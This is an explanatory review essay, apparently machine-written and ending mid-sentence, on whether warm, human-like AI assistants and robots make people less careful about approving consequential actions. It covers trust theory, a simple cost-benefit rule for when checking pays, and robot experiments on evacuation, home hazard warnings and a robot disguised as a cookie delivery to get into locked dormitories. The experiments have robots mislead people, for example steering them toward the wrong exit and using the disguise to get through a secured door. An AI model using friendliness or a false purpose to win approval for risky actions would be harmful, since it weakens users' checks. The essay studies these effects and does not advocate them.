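# Do warm, human-like AI interfaces make users less careful about consequential actions?

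## What caution is, and why a friendly machine might change it

Some AI assistants, usually called agents, now carry out tasks for people as well as answering their questions. An agent can pay a bill, send a message or delete a folder. These are consequential actions, meaning they are costly or hard to undo, so many agents first ask the user to confirm. That request is called an approval prompt. Suppose an assistant with a pleasant human voice thanks its user for being so organised this month, mentions that the electrician's invoice for 500 pounds has come in, and asks whether to pay it. The user can take a minute or two to open the invoice and check the account number, or can just say yes.

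Would the same user check the request more carefully if it appeared as a line of grey text with two buttons? Psychologists and engineers have studied versions of this question for more than thirty years, using desktop computers, robots and, more recently, chatbots. Their answers depend a good deal on what they count as caution.

### Four behaviours

In the payment case caution covers at least four things, and an experimenter can record each of them without the others.

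- **Noticing a hazard.** The account number differs from last month's, or the amount has an extra zero. Vigilance means continued attention to signs like these. An experimenter can plant one and see whether the user mentions it.
- **Verifying.** The user checks the assistant's output against another source before accepting it, for instance by opening the invoice or ringing the electrician. Clicks, minutes and phone calls are all easy to count.
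- **Accepting or rejecting output.** The assistant states that the invoice is genuine, and the user either goes along with that or doesn't. Here the experimenter needs some outputs that are known to be wrong.
- **Approving an action.** The user says yes, and the money leaves the account.

People often check for errors, notice them, or refuse an action without doing the other two. One user may notice an odd account number but approve the payment anyway because they are hurried or embarrassed. Another may open the invoice and miss the wrong digit. A third may refuse without looking at anything because paying by machine feels uncomfortable. So a finding that people believe more wrong answers from a friendly chatbot doesn't show whether they would also approve a wrong payment.

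A cautious user can still accept the machine's output when it is right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct output or correcting wrong output, underreliance as rejecting correct output, and overreliance as accepting wrong output. Suppose a warm voice raises acceptance of wrong payments from 30% to 40%. If acceptance of correct payments also rises, from 80% to 90%, users have mostly become more willing to approve payments in general. If it stays at 80%, they have become worse at telling correct payments from wrong ones. An experiment that shows people only wrong outputs can't distinguish the two cases.

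### What people feel and what they do

Much of the research measures trust, which is a feeling about a machine. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review that later work still draws on, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or any automated system, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. For example, a user who trusts the assistant completely may still check an invoice because their employer requires it, and a user in a hurry to catch a train may approve an action despite distrusting the assistant.

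*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also treats overreliance as something people do, whatever they report feeling. Other researchers use the terms more loosely. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) explicitly uses a person's decision to use a system as a proxy for trust. A reader who sees "overtrust" in a title therefore has to check whether the researchers used a questionnaire or observed what people did.

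Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. They also distinguish trust in one function from trust in the whole machine, which matters for assistants with many functions. Someone who has enjoyed months of good conversation with an assistant has learned how well it converses, not whether it copies account numbers correctly, but could easily trust it with both.

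People can also rely too much on machines without a friendly interface. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence because it comes from a machine, and a plain dialog box can trigger it as well as a cheerful voice can. Any test of friendliness therefore needs a plain machine for comparison, because otherwise the experimenter may mistake automation bias for an effect of warmth.

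The assistant in the example has three qualities that we need to separate. Its voice is part of its human likeness, meaning features such as a face, a name or conversational speech that invite people to treat a machine as a person. Its thanks are part of its warmth, meaning signals of friendliness and good intent such as praise, empathy or emojis. Its competence is how able and accurate it seems, perhaps because it paid the last ten bills correctly. Human likeness and warmth can occur separately, as in a plain text box full of emojis or a lifelike face that reads out a bank balance with no warmth.

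Some researchers define warmth as the user's impression of a system, not the signals that produce it. *Effect of AI empathy perception on employees' prosocial behavior*, for example, describes warmth as a psychological reaction rather than an intrinsic trait of the system. The distinction matters because designers control only the signals, and a signal meant to be warm may seem fake to a user.

### Why style might matter at all

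The oldest theory behind the experiments is that people apply social rules to computers. Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation*, concluded from a long series of studies that people treat computers and television as real people and places. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, stressed that people do this without thinking. The proposed evolutionary reason is that for almost all of human history only living creatures, and mostly other humans, gave praise or asked favours, so the brain has no separate way of handling praise from a machine.

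Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, explains that Nass and his colleagues distinguished social responses to computers from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief that a machine has human traits. Under their theory, usually called "computers are social actors" (CASA), people can respond socially to a machine without that belief. *The User-In-Context Framework (2026)* notes that the effects appeared even in users who denied that computers deserved social treatment. If that is right, asking users whether they think of the assistant as a person won't reveal much about how they will treat it.

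The best-known case is politeness. In the original study, people rated a computer more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. An approval prompt is similar, because the machine that prepared the payment also asks the user to judge its work. If the politeness effect carries over, the user has a reason to approve the payment that is unrelated to whether the account number is correct.

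The effect may not carry over, since Heyselaar repeated the study with desktop computers and did not find it. Heyselaar suspects that people respond this way only to novel technology. *The Artificial Personality Model (2026)* still treats the theory's core assumption as valid, with desktop PCs as a possible exception. The early experiments also mostly used single sessions with simple, fixed-rule computers, so they don't establish how people respond to an assistant they have used for months.

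Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that people judge strangers mainly on two things, whether they mean well (warmth) and whether they are able to act on their intentions (competence). People judge warmth first and give it more weight, which makes sense when a stranger might be dangerous. "Warmth" here includes sincerity, trustworthiness and morality as well as friendliness. Among people, friendliness may be a tolerable guide to the other three. But a developer chose a payment assistant's cheerful tone or trained the system to produce it, and the user cannot tell from that tone whether the account number is right.

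*Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) applies the scheme to AI agents and ties warmth to shared interests, meaning how far the other party's goals match one's own. It makes sense to care about this with a salesman, but an assistant that fully shares the user's goals can still misread an invoice.

Fiske and colleagues also say that a single mean act can end a person's reputation for warmth, while someone known to be competent can make occasional mistakes and still seem competent, like the absent-minded professor. If users judged machines this way, an assistant with a good record would still seem competent after an occasional wrong payment. The pattern probably does not fully apply to machines, though, because Ibrahim and colleagues list past errors among the reasons people come to ignore machines that are usually accurate.

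People differ in how much they see a machine as a person. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, define anthropomorphism as giving nonhuman things humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions, and name conditions that make it more likely. Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, explain how these conditions apply to robots. People who want social contact look for it, and will find it in objects if they have no other source. People who need to understand or control something unpredictable may explain its behavior as they would a person's. The more a thing looks or moves like a human, the more readily knowledge about humans comes to mind.

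A lonely user and a busy accountant may respond to different things in the same voice, so an average over both could hide a large effect in one of them. Designers can also misjudge what looks human. Crowell and colleagues expected people to see more of a person in their humanoid robot than in a machine-like one, but found the reverse on one measure, perhaps because the humanoid was small and looked like a toy.

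### When a check is worth making

None of this makes it a mistake to skip a check. Checks take time, and someone who rang the electrician about every bill would have little use for an assistant. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice of this sort, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of going along with the machine. People rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, for example. A simple rule captures the trade-off. A check pays when

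chance of error × loss × chance the check catches it > cost of the check.

The rule comes from comparing the user's average loss with and without a check. Let *p* be the chance of error, *L* the loss an error causes, *c* the chance that a check catches it, and *k* the effort of checking, measured in the same units as *L*. Without a check, the average loss is *pL*. With one, it is *k* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L*, because the user makes the effort every time and still suffers the errors the check misses. The average loss is smaller with a check exactly when *pcL* is greater than *k*.

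Suppose the electrician's invoice has a 2% chance of being wrong, an error would cost the user 500 pounds, and a check catches 80% of errors and takes a pound's worth of time. Checking prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 500 × 0.8, or 8 pounds, which is more than the 1 pound it costs, so the user should check. The average total cost is 10 pounds without a check and 3 pounds with one (1 for the time and 2 for the errors it misses).

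But users act on the chance of error they perceive, and they seldom know the true one. Suppose the friendly voice lowers the perceived chance to 0.1%. The left side falls to 0.40 pounds, less than the cost of the check, so the user skips it. The true chance is still 2%, so each skipped check loses the user a net 7 pounds on average. The user is unlikely to find out soon, because 49 in 50 payments go through without trouble, and each seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary.

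With these numbers, the user checks only if the felt chance is above 0.25%, or one in 400. If a friendly voice lowered it from 2% to 1%, the change might well show up on a trust questionnaire, but the user would still check. A drop from 0.3% to 0.2% would hardly show up on the questionnaire, yet the user would stop checking. So even in a perfectly consistent user, the size of a change in attitude may not match the change in behaviour. Whether to check also depends on the stakes. At a felt chance of 0.1%, a transfer of 50,000 pounds still gives 40 on the left side, so the same relaxed user ought to check it.

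Friendliness could also affect the other terms. Ullrich and colleagues quote a definition of overtrust in robots as underestimating the loss, the chance of a mistake, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues add people's confidence in their own judgement, which here would affect how likely they think they are to spot an error. Politeness would affect the cost of checking. If querying a kind helper feels as unpleasant as losing more than 7 pounds, the user will skip the check even though they correctly believe that one payment in 50 is wrong, so telling them how often the assistant errs would not help.

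Recent formal models have the same basic structure. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation (2026)*, which deals with chains of AI agents checking one another's work, adds the chance that a step fails regardless of the check. For example, reading an invoice carefully does not stop the bank from garbling the transfer. If that chance is zero and the choice is between one check and none, the model reduces to the rule above. *PA-User (2026)* describes a simulated user who accepts, verifies or discards each item according to trust, stakes and a limited budget of effort. The stakes are set at 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday topics. When all the stakes are set to zero, the simulated user accepts everything.

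People don't actually do this multiplication. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the weighing is largely subconscious, and they left trust out of their experiments. Their account is also in tension with Nass and Moon's. If people weigh pros and cons, however roughly, they should grow more careful as the stakes rise, and a friendly voice should matter less for a house deposit than for a pizza. But if the social response is automatic, higher stakes may not make them much more careful.

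### Three rival predictions

The simplest expectation is that warmth makes users less careful. Fiske and colleagues note that when people judge a single individual, their ratings of warmth and competence tend to rise together, though only modestly, a pattern psychologists call the halo effect. Users would then think a kind assistant more accurate and expect fewer errors from it. Politeness would also make them less inclined to check its work. If two versions of an assistant made the same mistakes, we would expect users of the warm one to check less and accept more wrong output.

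Warmth could also make a machine seem less competent and its users more careful. When people compare two targets, the one that seems warmer often seems less able. *The many faces of compensation* (Schmitz, Vanbeneden and Yzerbyt, 2024) gives the example of Italians, whom people saw as warmer but less competent than Belgians. A chirpy banking assistant might likewise seem less competent than a terse one. Since this compensation effect depends on comparison, it should appear mostly in people who use both assistants, and the halo effect in people who meet only one. Two sound experiments could easily get opposite results just because one showed people both assistants and the other showed them only one.

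Alternatively, style may matter little compared with apparent competence. If so, users care whether the last ten bills were right, and one visible mistake outweighs any amount of charm. Samson and Zaleskiewicz report that earlier findings are mixed. A pooled analysis of studies with robots found that competence-related characteristics influenced trust most, while another study found that warmth mattered more.

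This last prediction is hard to test because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, human-like language can itself change how competent a system seems. A friendly voice might reduce checking only because it makes the assistant sound capable. An experimenter who didn't ask participants how capable the assistant sounded would then attribute the effect to warmth.

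## Robots and physical hazards: a mock fire and an oven left on

Experiments with robots in buildings give good evidence of what people do, rather than what they say in questionnaires, because a camera can record which door someone leaves by. Engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) staged a mock fire in which a robot pointed away from the marked exit. A group at the University of Hertfordshire had a robot tell people that the oven was on. Caution might mean doubting the first robot and listening to the second, so anything that makes people go along with robots could be harmful in the first case and helpful in the second.

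### The mock fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a rescue robot in an emergency just after watching it get lost. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), an account from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, describes the procedure. The team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the real purpose of the study. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room to fill in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which led some volunteers straight to the conference room and others first into the wrong room, where it circled twice.

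Once the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with its white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was in another direction and was marked with exit signs.

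In the main experiment, 13 people had seen the robot go straight to the room and 13 had seen it take a roundabout route, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, slides by Alan Wagner, one of the researchers. All 26 followed it in the emergency. The technology site Ubergizmo (2016) reported that 30 people had taken part, but that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and two more stayed in the room. The result therefore covers only people who came out and saw where the robot was pointing. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest effect of the earlier failure. If one person in ten would abandon a robot that had got lost, a group of 13 would contain no such person about a quarter of the time.

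The researchers then tried worse robots on the remaining 16 volunteers. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. Five people met a robot that could not move. For another six, the robot pointed during the alarm to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the entrance.

Gizmodo reported that two of those six squeezed past a couch into the dark room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers retrieved them, and two left by the marked exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives Robinette's totals for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. Subtracting the other groups leaves ten people whose robot had broken down or could not move,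 nine of whom still followed its directions.

The dark room is the clearest case of overreliance because the robot was plainly wrong, but only two people went in. In the main experiment, the robot sent people away from a smoky hallway towards another exit, which could have been good advice. Gizmodo suggests that volunteers may have assumed the robot's makers had programmed it to find the best exit, which is what an emergency guide robot is for.

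### Why they followed it

The researchers suspect that the robot became an "authority figure", which people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. Wagner added that people seem to think such robots know more about the world than the robots actually do. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that feeling in danger may itself increase trust, and that frightened people may shift responsibility for the decision onto the robot.

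Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because people in simulated evacuations were also in a hurry and did react to a robot's mistakes. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had online participants find their way out of virtual mazes, with either a bonus for speed or a time limit for survival. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds. A bad one took 90 seconds, or drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. Bad guidance cut reported trust by 53%, and reported trust was closely correlated with the decision to use the robot (0.745, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Even so, some people in pilot tests kept following a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was.

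Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, ran a larger simulation with 480 people and a 40-second countdown. When the robot led people towards an exit, 75% followed it. Only 60% did if the robot had earlier driven in a figure of eight on the way to the meeting room, and 45% if a crowd of simulated people ran the other way. With both the mistake and the crowd, 12% followed. So people weigh other evidence against a robot's guidance, at least on a screen. When the robot stood still and pointed the way to another robot, at most 27% followed in any condition.

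Something about the physical experiment must have made the difference. Wagner's slides report that the volunteers gave the emergency low scores for realism. If they doubted that the fire was real, fear, the most obvious explanation, can't explain much, and it is more likely that they assumed the experiment was safe. A volunteer who thinks the smoke is part of the study will probably think the robot is too, and will recently have followed it on the researchers' instructions. Checking for another exit is pointless if nothing bad can happen. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, accepts that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment. Word also spreads quickly when the volunteers all come from one university. Researchers can get around this by testing people who don't know they are taking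 part, as Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, did with a robot outside a locked student dormitory.

Perhaps more importantly, according to the slides, most volunteers were looking at the robot and didn't notice the exit sign. They therefore didn't decide to trust the robot over the sign. A less trusted robot with the same flashing lights might have drawn just as many people away from the exit.

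The experiment also had no group without a robot, so nobody knows how many people would have used the back exit anyway. Probably few would have, since evacuees tend to leave through the door they entered, according to Wagner's slides. Later physical tests had mixed results. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues found that 12 of 14 people followed a robot to a more distant, unfamiliar exit, although both exits had signs. That robot had made no mistakes beforehand. But in a test by another research group, described in Wagner's 2021 paper, only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot.

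None of this shows that friendliness made people follow the robot. All the volunteers in the mock fire met the same design, a brightly lit machine with pointer arms, so the researchers could not compare a warm robot with a cold one or a human-like robot with a plain one. A friendlier version could not have attracted more followers in the main experiment anyway, because everyone already followed the existing robot.

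Wagner's own design advice would tend to make evacuation robots less warm. Such a robot should "be authoritative", with police-style beacon lights and forceful gestures, and designers should avoid anything childish. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a virtual-reality experiment that fills some of the gaps. Participants meet one of two robots that differ in human likeness, or a robot that switches itself off when the emergency starts. The switched-off condition shows what people do without guidance. Before the emergency, the robot tells participants they are free to leave it and explore, so that they don't assume they have to follow it.

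The Georgia Tech group came closer to testing a social signal in virtual evacuations with more than 1,600 people. After taking a roundabout route, the robot apologised, promised to be a better guide, or offered a fact, such as that the other exit was blocked. Wagner concludes in the slides that apologies and promises could repair trust if they came at the right time. In one comparison, trust was about 23% when the message came early and about 70% when it came late. An apology alone gives no information about where the exit is, so the robot's politeness may explain the effect. Apparent competence could also explain it, since a robot that apologises for a detour has noticed that it made one.

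### The oven left on

The Hertfordshire researchers worried about the opposite failure, in which a person ignores a robot's good warning. *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?* (Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian, 2019) reports a preliminary experiment with 30 people in a four-bedroom house that the university uses for robot research. The researchers call a robot socially credible if it shows a well-integrated set of social behaviours that suit the setting, such as keeping a comfortable distance and speaking politely.

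Fifteen people met a robot that followed these norms, and fifteen met one that broke them. The polite robot greeted people with "Hello and welcome to Robot House" and interrupted them with "Excuse me?", while the rude one used "Another one, then" and "Hey!" The rude robot also stood too far away when greeting people, passed too close to them, interrupted from behind and kept its head down. Both groups got the same hazard warnings.

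Each participant sat in the living room solving Sudoku puzzles, which gave them a reason to ignore the robot. The researchers had explained that the robot could read the sensors in the house and that participants could decide whether to act on what it told them. The robot interrupted four times, to warn that the oven was on, that some power plugs were on, that plugs were on again, and that a second robot in the bedroom was overheating. The researchers recorded whether people stood up, whether they switched the device off and, for the plugs and the second robot, how long they took.

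People with the polite robot tended to respond more, especially to the second warning about the plugs. If they got up, they almost always switched the device off. Some people with the rude robot got up but decided not to touch anything, and those who switched off the plugs took longer on average.

This is weak evidence, because none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers had not expected significant questionnaire results from so few people. Groups of 15 can establish little. Suppose 12 people had acted on the polite robot's warning and 8 on the rude one's. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in four even if manners made no difference.

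It is also unclear whether warmth had anything to do with the trend. Participants gave the polite robot an average warmth rating of 2.70 and the rude one 2.79, so the polite greeting and thanks did not make it seem warmer. The polite robot scored higher on likeability (3.96 against 3.58) and competence (4.57 against 4.34), and lower on discomfort (1.80 against 2.29). If the trend is real, politeness may have encouraged people to act or rudeness may have put them off, and we can't tell which because the study had no neutral robot for comparison. If rudeness put people off, the result would tell us little about what happens when a designer makes an ordinary assistant friendlier.

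Holthaus and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have acted because they liked the polite robot and wanted to interact with it, or because they trusted its judgement of the hazard over their own. Only the second explanation involves trust, but a sensor on a power plug would record the same thing in either case.

The University of Hertfordshire's *Social credibility and safety of assistive home companions*, a summary of the wider project, expands on the second explanation, reporting that people who had met the non-credible robot indicated they were checking whether it was "right" about the hazard. This disbelief was clearest with a minor hazard. People with the credible robot were more likely to accept its assessment, even when it contradicted their own experience. The second plug warning may be an example, because someone who had switched the plugs off a few minutes earlier would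 have had good reason to think they were still off.

People's opinion of a robot also doesn't always predict whether they will do as it asks. In an earlier Hertfordshire experiment, reported in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had a home robot behave either correctly or faultily and then make unusual requests. The faults changed how people saw the robot, but according to Robinette and colleagues' summary, people carried out the requests anyway. So we can't use pooled ratings of how safe people feel around robots to predict whether they will act on a robot's warning.

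### Obeying a warning and ignoring one

The warnings in the two experiments came from different sources, so "people obey robots" is too simple a summary of both. In the Hertfordshire house, the robot gave the warning, and people might ignore it. In the mock fire, the danger was that people would follow the robot and disregard exit signs that marked another way out.

A payment assistant could either give a warning or contradict one. It might tell the user that the electrician's account number has changed since last month, or it might cheerfully suggest going ahead while the bank displays a warning about the number. A user who readily goes along with the assistant will be safer in the first case and less safe in the second. Evidence that people act on a polite machine's warnings therefore doesn't show that they would ignore someone else's warning because the machine suggested going ahead, although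 the same willingness to believe the machine could lead to both.

Ignoring machines is also a hazard. Holthaus and colleagues cite drivers who switched off a speed-warning and navigation system because it irritated them, even though they accepted that the warnings made them safer. They also describe pilots who tried to debug the automation when a cockpit alert conflicted with what they thought the aircraft was doing. A more agreeable manner might have kept the drivers listening, but it is less clear that it would have helped the pilots, who took the alert for a malfunction.

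Even when the machine gives the warning, its credibility can help or harm, depending on whether the warning is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people ignore 30% of a rude robot's warnings, check 40% and obey 30% without checking. With a polite robot, they ignore 10%, check 20% and obey 70% without checking. Assume also that a check always reveals whether the warning is true, and that 90% of warnings are true.

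| | Rude robot | Polite robot |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings ignored (of 90) | 27 | 9 |
| False warnings obeyed (of 10) | 3 | 7 |

The polite robot prevents 18 missed hazards but causes 4 extra mistaken actions, so it does more good than harm unless a mistaken action is more than 4.5 times as harmful as a missed hazard. In a kitchen, a mistaken action does almost no harm, because the worst outcome is a wasted walk and a cold oven. But if half the warnings were false, the polite robot would prevent 10 missed hazards and cause 20 extra mistaken actions, so it would do more harm than good if a mistaken action were more than half as harmful as a missed hazard. A false fraud alert that persuades someone to move their savings to another account could easily be that harmful.

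The Hertfordshire experiment supports only part of this account. It weakly suggests that people act more on a credible robot's warnings, and participants said they checked a non-credible robot's warnings. The researchers did not compare true warnings with harmful false ones, so they did not measure how much damage reduced checking would do. The mock fire experiment lacked a comparison with correct directions, because no group saw the robot point to the marked exit. So neither experiment can separate worse judgement from a general willingness to follow the robot.

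Checking was also unusually easy in the Hertfordshire house. Anyone who goes to turn off an oven will see whether it is on, so even a person who fully believes the robot ends up checking. But a user can approve a payment in a chat window without opening the invoice.

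## A robot that asks to be let into a locked building

Holding a door open for a stranger is much like granting a permission on a computer, because both take a second and are hard to undo. In March 2016, Booth and colleagues had a robot ask people to let it into two Harvard dormitories that residents enter with a swipe card. Unlike the volunteers in the mock fire, the people who met this robot didn't know they were in an experiment.

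The robot was a Turtlebot, a small wheeled machine. A hidden operator drove it and chose what it said in a synthetic, male-sounding voice. When someone approached the door, the robot said "Hello! Would you let me in?" and, if the person ignored it, "Please!" The door closed too quickly for the robot to get through alone, so someone had to hold the door or press the wheelchair button. Residents had good reason to refuse, because signs at every entrance told them not to let others follow them in, and less than a week earlier all students had received an email about thieves who got in that way. The researchers spoke to people only after they had met the robot, and then asked for their consent to be included.

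In some trials the robot stood inside and asked to be let out. In others the researchers presented it as a cookie delivery robot from an invented company, Robot Grub. They ran 72 trials with 108 people, 47 of whom were alone. The last column of the table gives an exact 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true rates consistent with such a small sample.

| Who met the robot | Request | Helped | 95% interval |
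|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Enter, no disguise | 3 of 16 (19%) | 4–46% |
| Individuals | Exit, no disguise | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% |
| Individuals | Enter, as cookie delivery | 16 of 21 (76%) | 53–92% |
| Groups | Enter, no disguise | 10 of 14 (71%) | 42–92% |
| Groups | Enter, as cookie delivery | 8 of 10 (80%) | 44–97% |

Only one group met the robot on the way out, and it helped.

### How much such small numbers support

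The disguise's effect on individuals is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among people who met the robot alone while it was trying to get in, 16 of 21 helped when it was disguised and 3 of 16 helped when it was not. If the disguise had made no difference, 19 helpers among 37 people would split at least this unevenly in about one in 1,200 experiments (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.0008). The disguise also worked at both dormitories, where 7 of 11 and 9 of 10 individuals let the disguised robot in. The size of the effect is much less certain. The observed increase is 57 percentage points, but the true one could plausibly be anything from about 25 to 75.

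The comparison between entering and leaving supports much less. Booth and colleagues expected people to let the robot out more readily than they let it in, because letting it out doesn't threaten security. Three of 16 let it in and 4 of 10 let it out. The difference was not significant, and Booth and colleagues concluded that people were as likely to do one as the other. But the data don't settle this, because a gap this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time (p = 0.37), and the results are just as compatible with a large real difference.

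Groups let the undisguised robot in far more often than individuals did, perhaps partly because only one member has to hold the door. If each person independently had a 19% chance of helping, a pair would help 34% of the time, well short of the 71% of groups that did. But the true individual rate could be 30%, and then pairs would help about half the time. The researchers suggest that people in groups suppressed private doubts or felt reassured by company. Some were also having fun, including one woman who let the cookie robot in only to share the video on Snapchat.

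### What the disguise changed

The disguise was a clear box on top of the robot, etched with the Robot Grub name and holding cookies from a late-night delivery company that students knew. The robot also said one extra sentence, "I am making a delivery." These changes made the robot more appealing, but they also gave it a plausible reason to go in and linked it to a company that people could complain to. Turning it away might also have left another resident without their order. The robot used the same voice, greeting and "Please!" with or without the cookies, so the experiment barely tests warmth, and the jump from 19% to 76% can't be attributed to friendliness alone.

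People's comments afterwards suggest why. Many who met the undisguised robot called the situation "weird" and said they couldn't tell what the robot was for. Nobody who met the cookie robot mentioned this, and almost everyone who was asked about it thought it was delivering cookies. Booth and colleagues conclude that the plain robot seemed less legitimate because it had no apparent purpose.

The interviews also suggest that some refusals had little to do with caution. People who walked past the plain robot said they "saw no harm" in leaving it alone. Six of the ten people who could have let it out didn't do so either, although they had no security reason to refuse. So the low rate of 19% may partly reflect indifference, in which case the disguise gave people a reason to get involved as well as making them less cautious.

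An experimenter would need at least two more robots to separate the effect of purpose from that of appeal. One would be cheerful and attractive but have no errand. The other would be drab and have a boring errand, such as delivering printer toner. If the toner robot got in nearly as often as the cookie robot, purpose would explain most of the effect.

*Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, by Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, tested a situation fairly close to that of the toner robot. Students in a university library followed a delivery robot that stopped outside a private common room, and had to decide where to leave a package. When the packages had no labels, 2 of 11 individuals took one inside. When they had labels, 5 of 7 did. A label gives the delivery a purpose without making the robot warmer, though for three of those seven the robot also spoke. The evidence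 is thin, because the labelled trials took place later, just before final exams, and the researchers excluded eight people from them who delivered nothing. If those eight were counted as staying out, the result for labelled packages would be 5 of 15.

Unexplained generosity may even put people off. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people rejected gifts from robots because they inferred bad intentions. Yet in the same research, 21 people stole cookies from the robot, while nobody stole from the human who took its place. People can evidently want the cookies without trusting whoever is offering them, so the Harvard disguise could have worked because people wanted the cookies or because they trusted the robot.

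A stated purpose is also as cheap to fake as a friendly tone. The Robot Grub website described the service as "coming soon", so a student who looked it up would have found a company that had not yet started delivering. One member of a group did ask the undisguised robot, "Do you have swipe?", meaning a card to open the door. The robot just repeated its request, and the group let it in. According to Harvard SEAS's *automaton we trust*, an article from the university's engineering school, it troubled Booth that only one person had stopped to consider whether the robot was authorised. That is a little harsh on the others, since people can wonder about something without saying it, and another student ran to fetch the security guard. (The guard knew about the study and let them both in. The researchers counted the student as not helping.)

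The payment assistant from the opening example is also warm and gives the user a reason to act, by mentioning that the electrician's invoice has come in. An experiment comparing it with a curt assistant that gave no reason would have the same confound as the Harvard experiment. To isolate the effect of warmth, both versions would have to mention the invoice.

### Thinking of a bomb and holding the door

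In 15 of the 72 trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb. Harvard had received several bomb threats in the previous four years, and the researchers didn't think these people were joking. In 13 of the 15 trials, they helped the robot anyway (7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups). People can therefore notice even a very serious hazard and still go ahead with the action.

The 87% doesn't establish that thinking of a bomb made people more likely to help. People who didn't mention a bomb helped in only 51% of trials, and Booth and colleagues report a trend towards more help from those who did (p = 0.078), but in another version of the abstract they describe the two groups as equally likely to open the door. The interview questions could easily have produced the gap. The researchers asked helpers what concerns or hesitations they had, which could prompt them to name a fear, but asked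 refusers why they hadn't let the robot through, so refusers could simply say "I was in a hurry". In 18 trials there was no interview. Some helpers may also have thought of a bomb only when the interviewer asked about concerns, so they would not be examples of people ignoring a hazard they had noticed.

These cases also don't fit well with the word "overtrust" in the paper's title. The researchers define overtrust as a belief that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk, but they count every successful entry as an instance of it. Someone who suspects a bomb and still holds the door doesn't have that belief, so something other than trust must have led them to let the robot in.

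Booth and colleagues suggest diffusion of responsibility as an explanation: each person assumes that someone else will deal with the problem. A dormitory with its own staff and guards would encourage this. They also suggest that people may find it rude to shut a robot out, which is close to Nass and Moon's account of social habits. A simpler possibility is that people thought of a bomb but considered it extremely unlikely. Even then, a check would have made sense. If the chance of a bomb is one in a million and the loss would be equivalent to 20 million pounds, any reliable check that costs less than 20 pounds is justified, and each dormitory had a guard on duty. If people could think of a bomb and still let the robot in, reminding users of a risk in an approval prompt may not make them much more careful either.

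People who suspected a prank helped less often, in 3 of 8 trials. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. It would be surprising if the risk of looking foolish deterred people more than the risk of an explosion.

### Odd requests from a friend's robot

The earlier Hertfordshire experiment with a faulty robot produced far more compliance. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes how 40 people came one at a time to the university's Robot House, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and the friend's robot greeted them. The robot worked properly with some visitors, but with others it got their selections wrong and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. It then asked each visitor to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe,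 and log in with a password it supplied.

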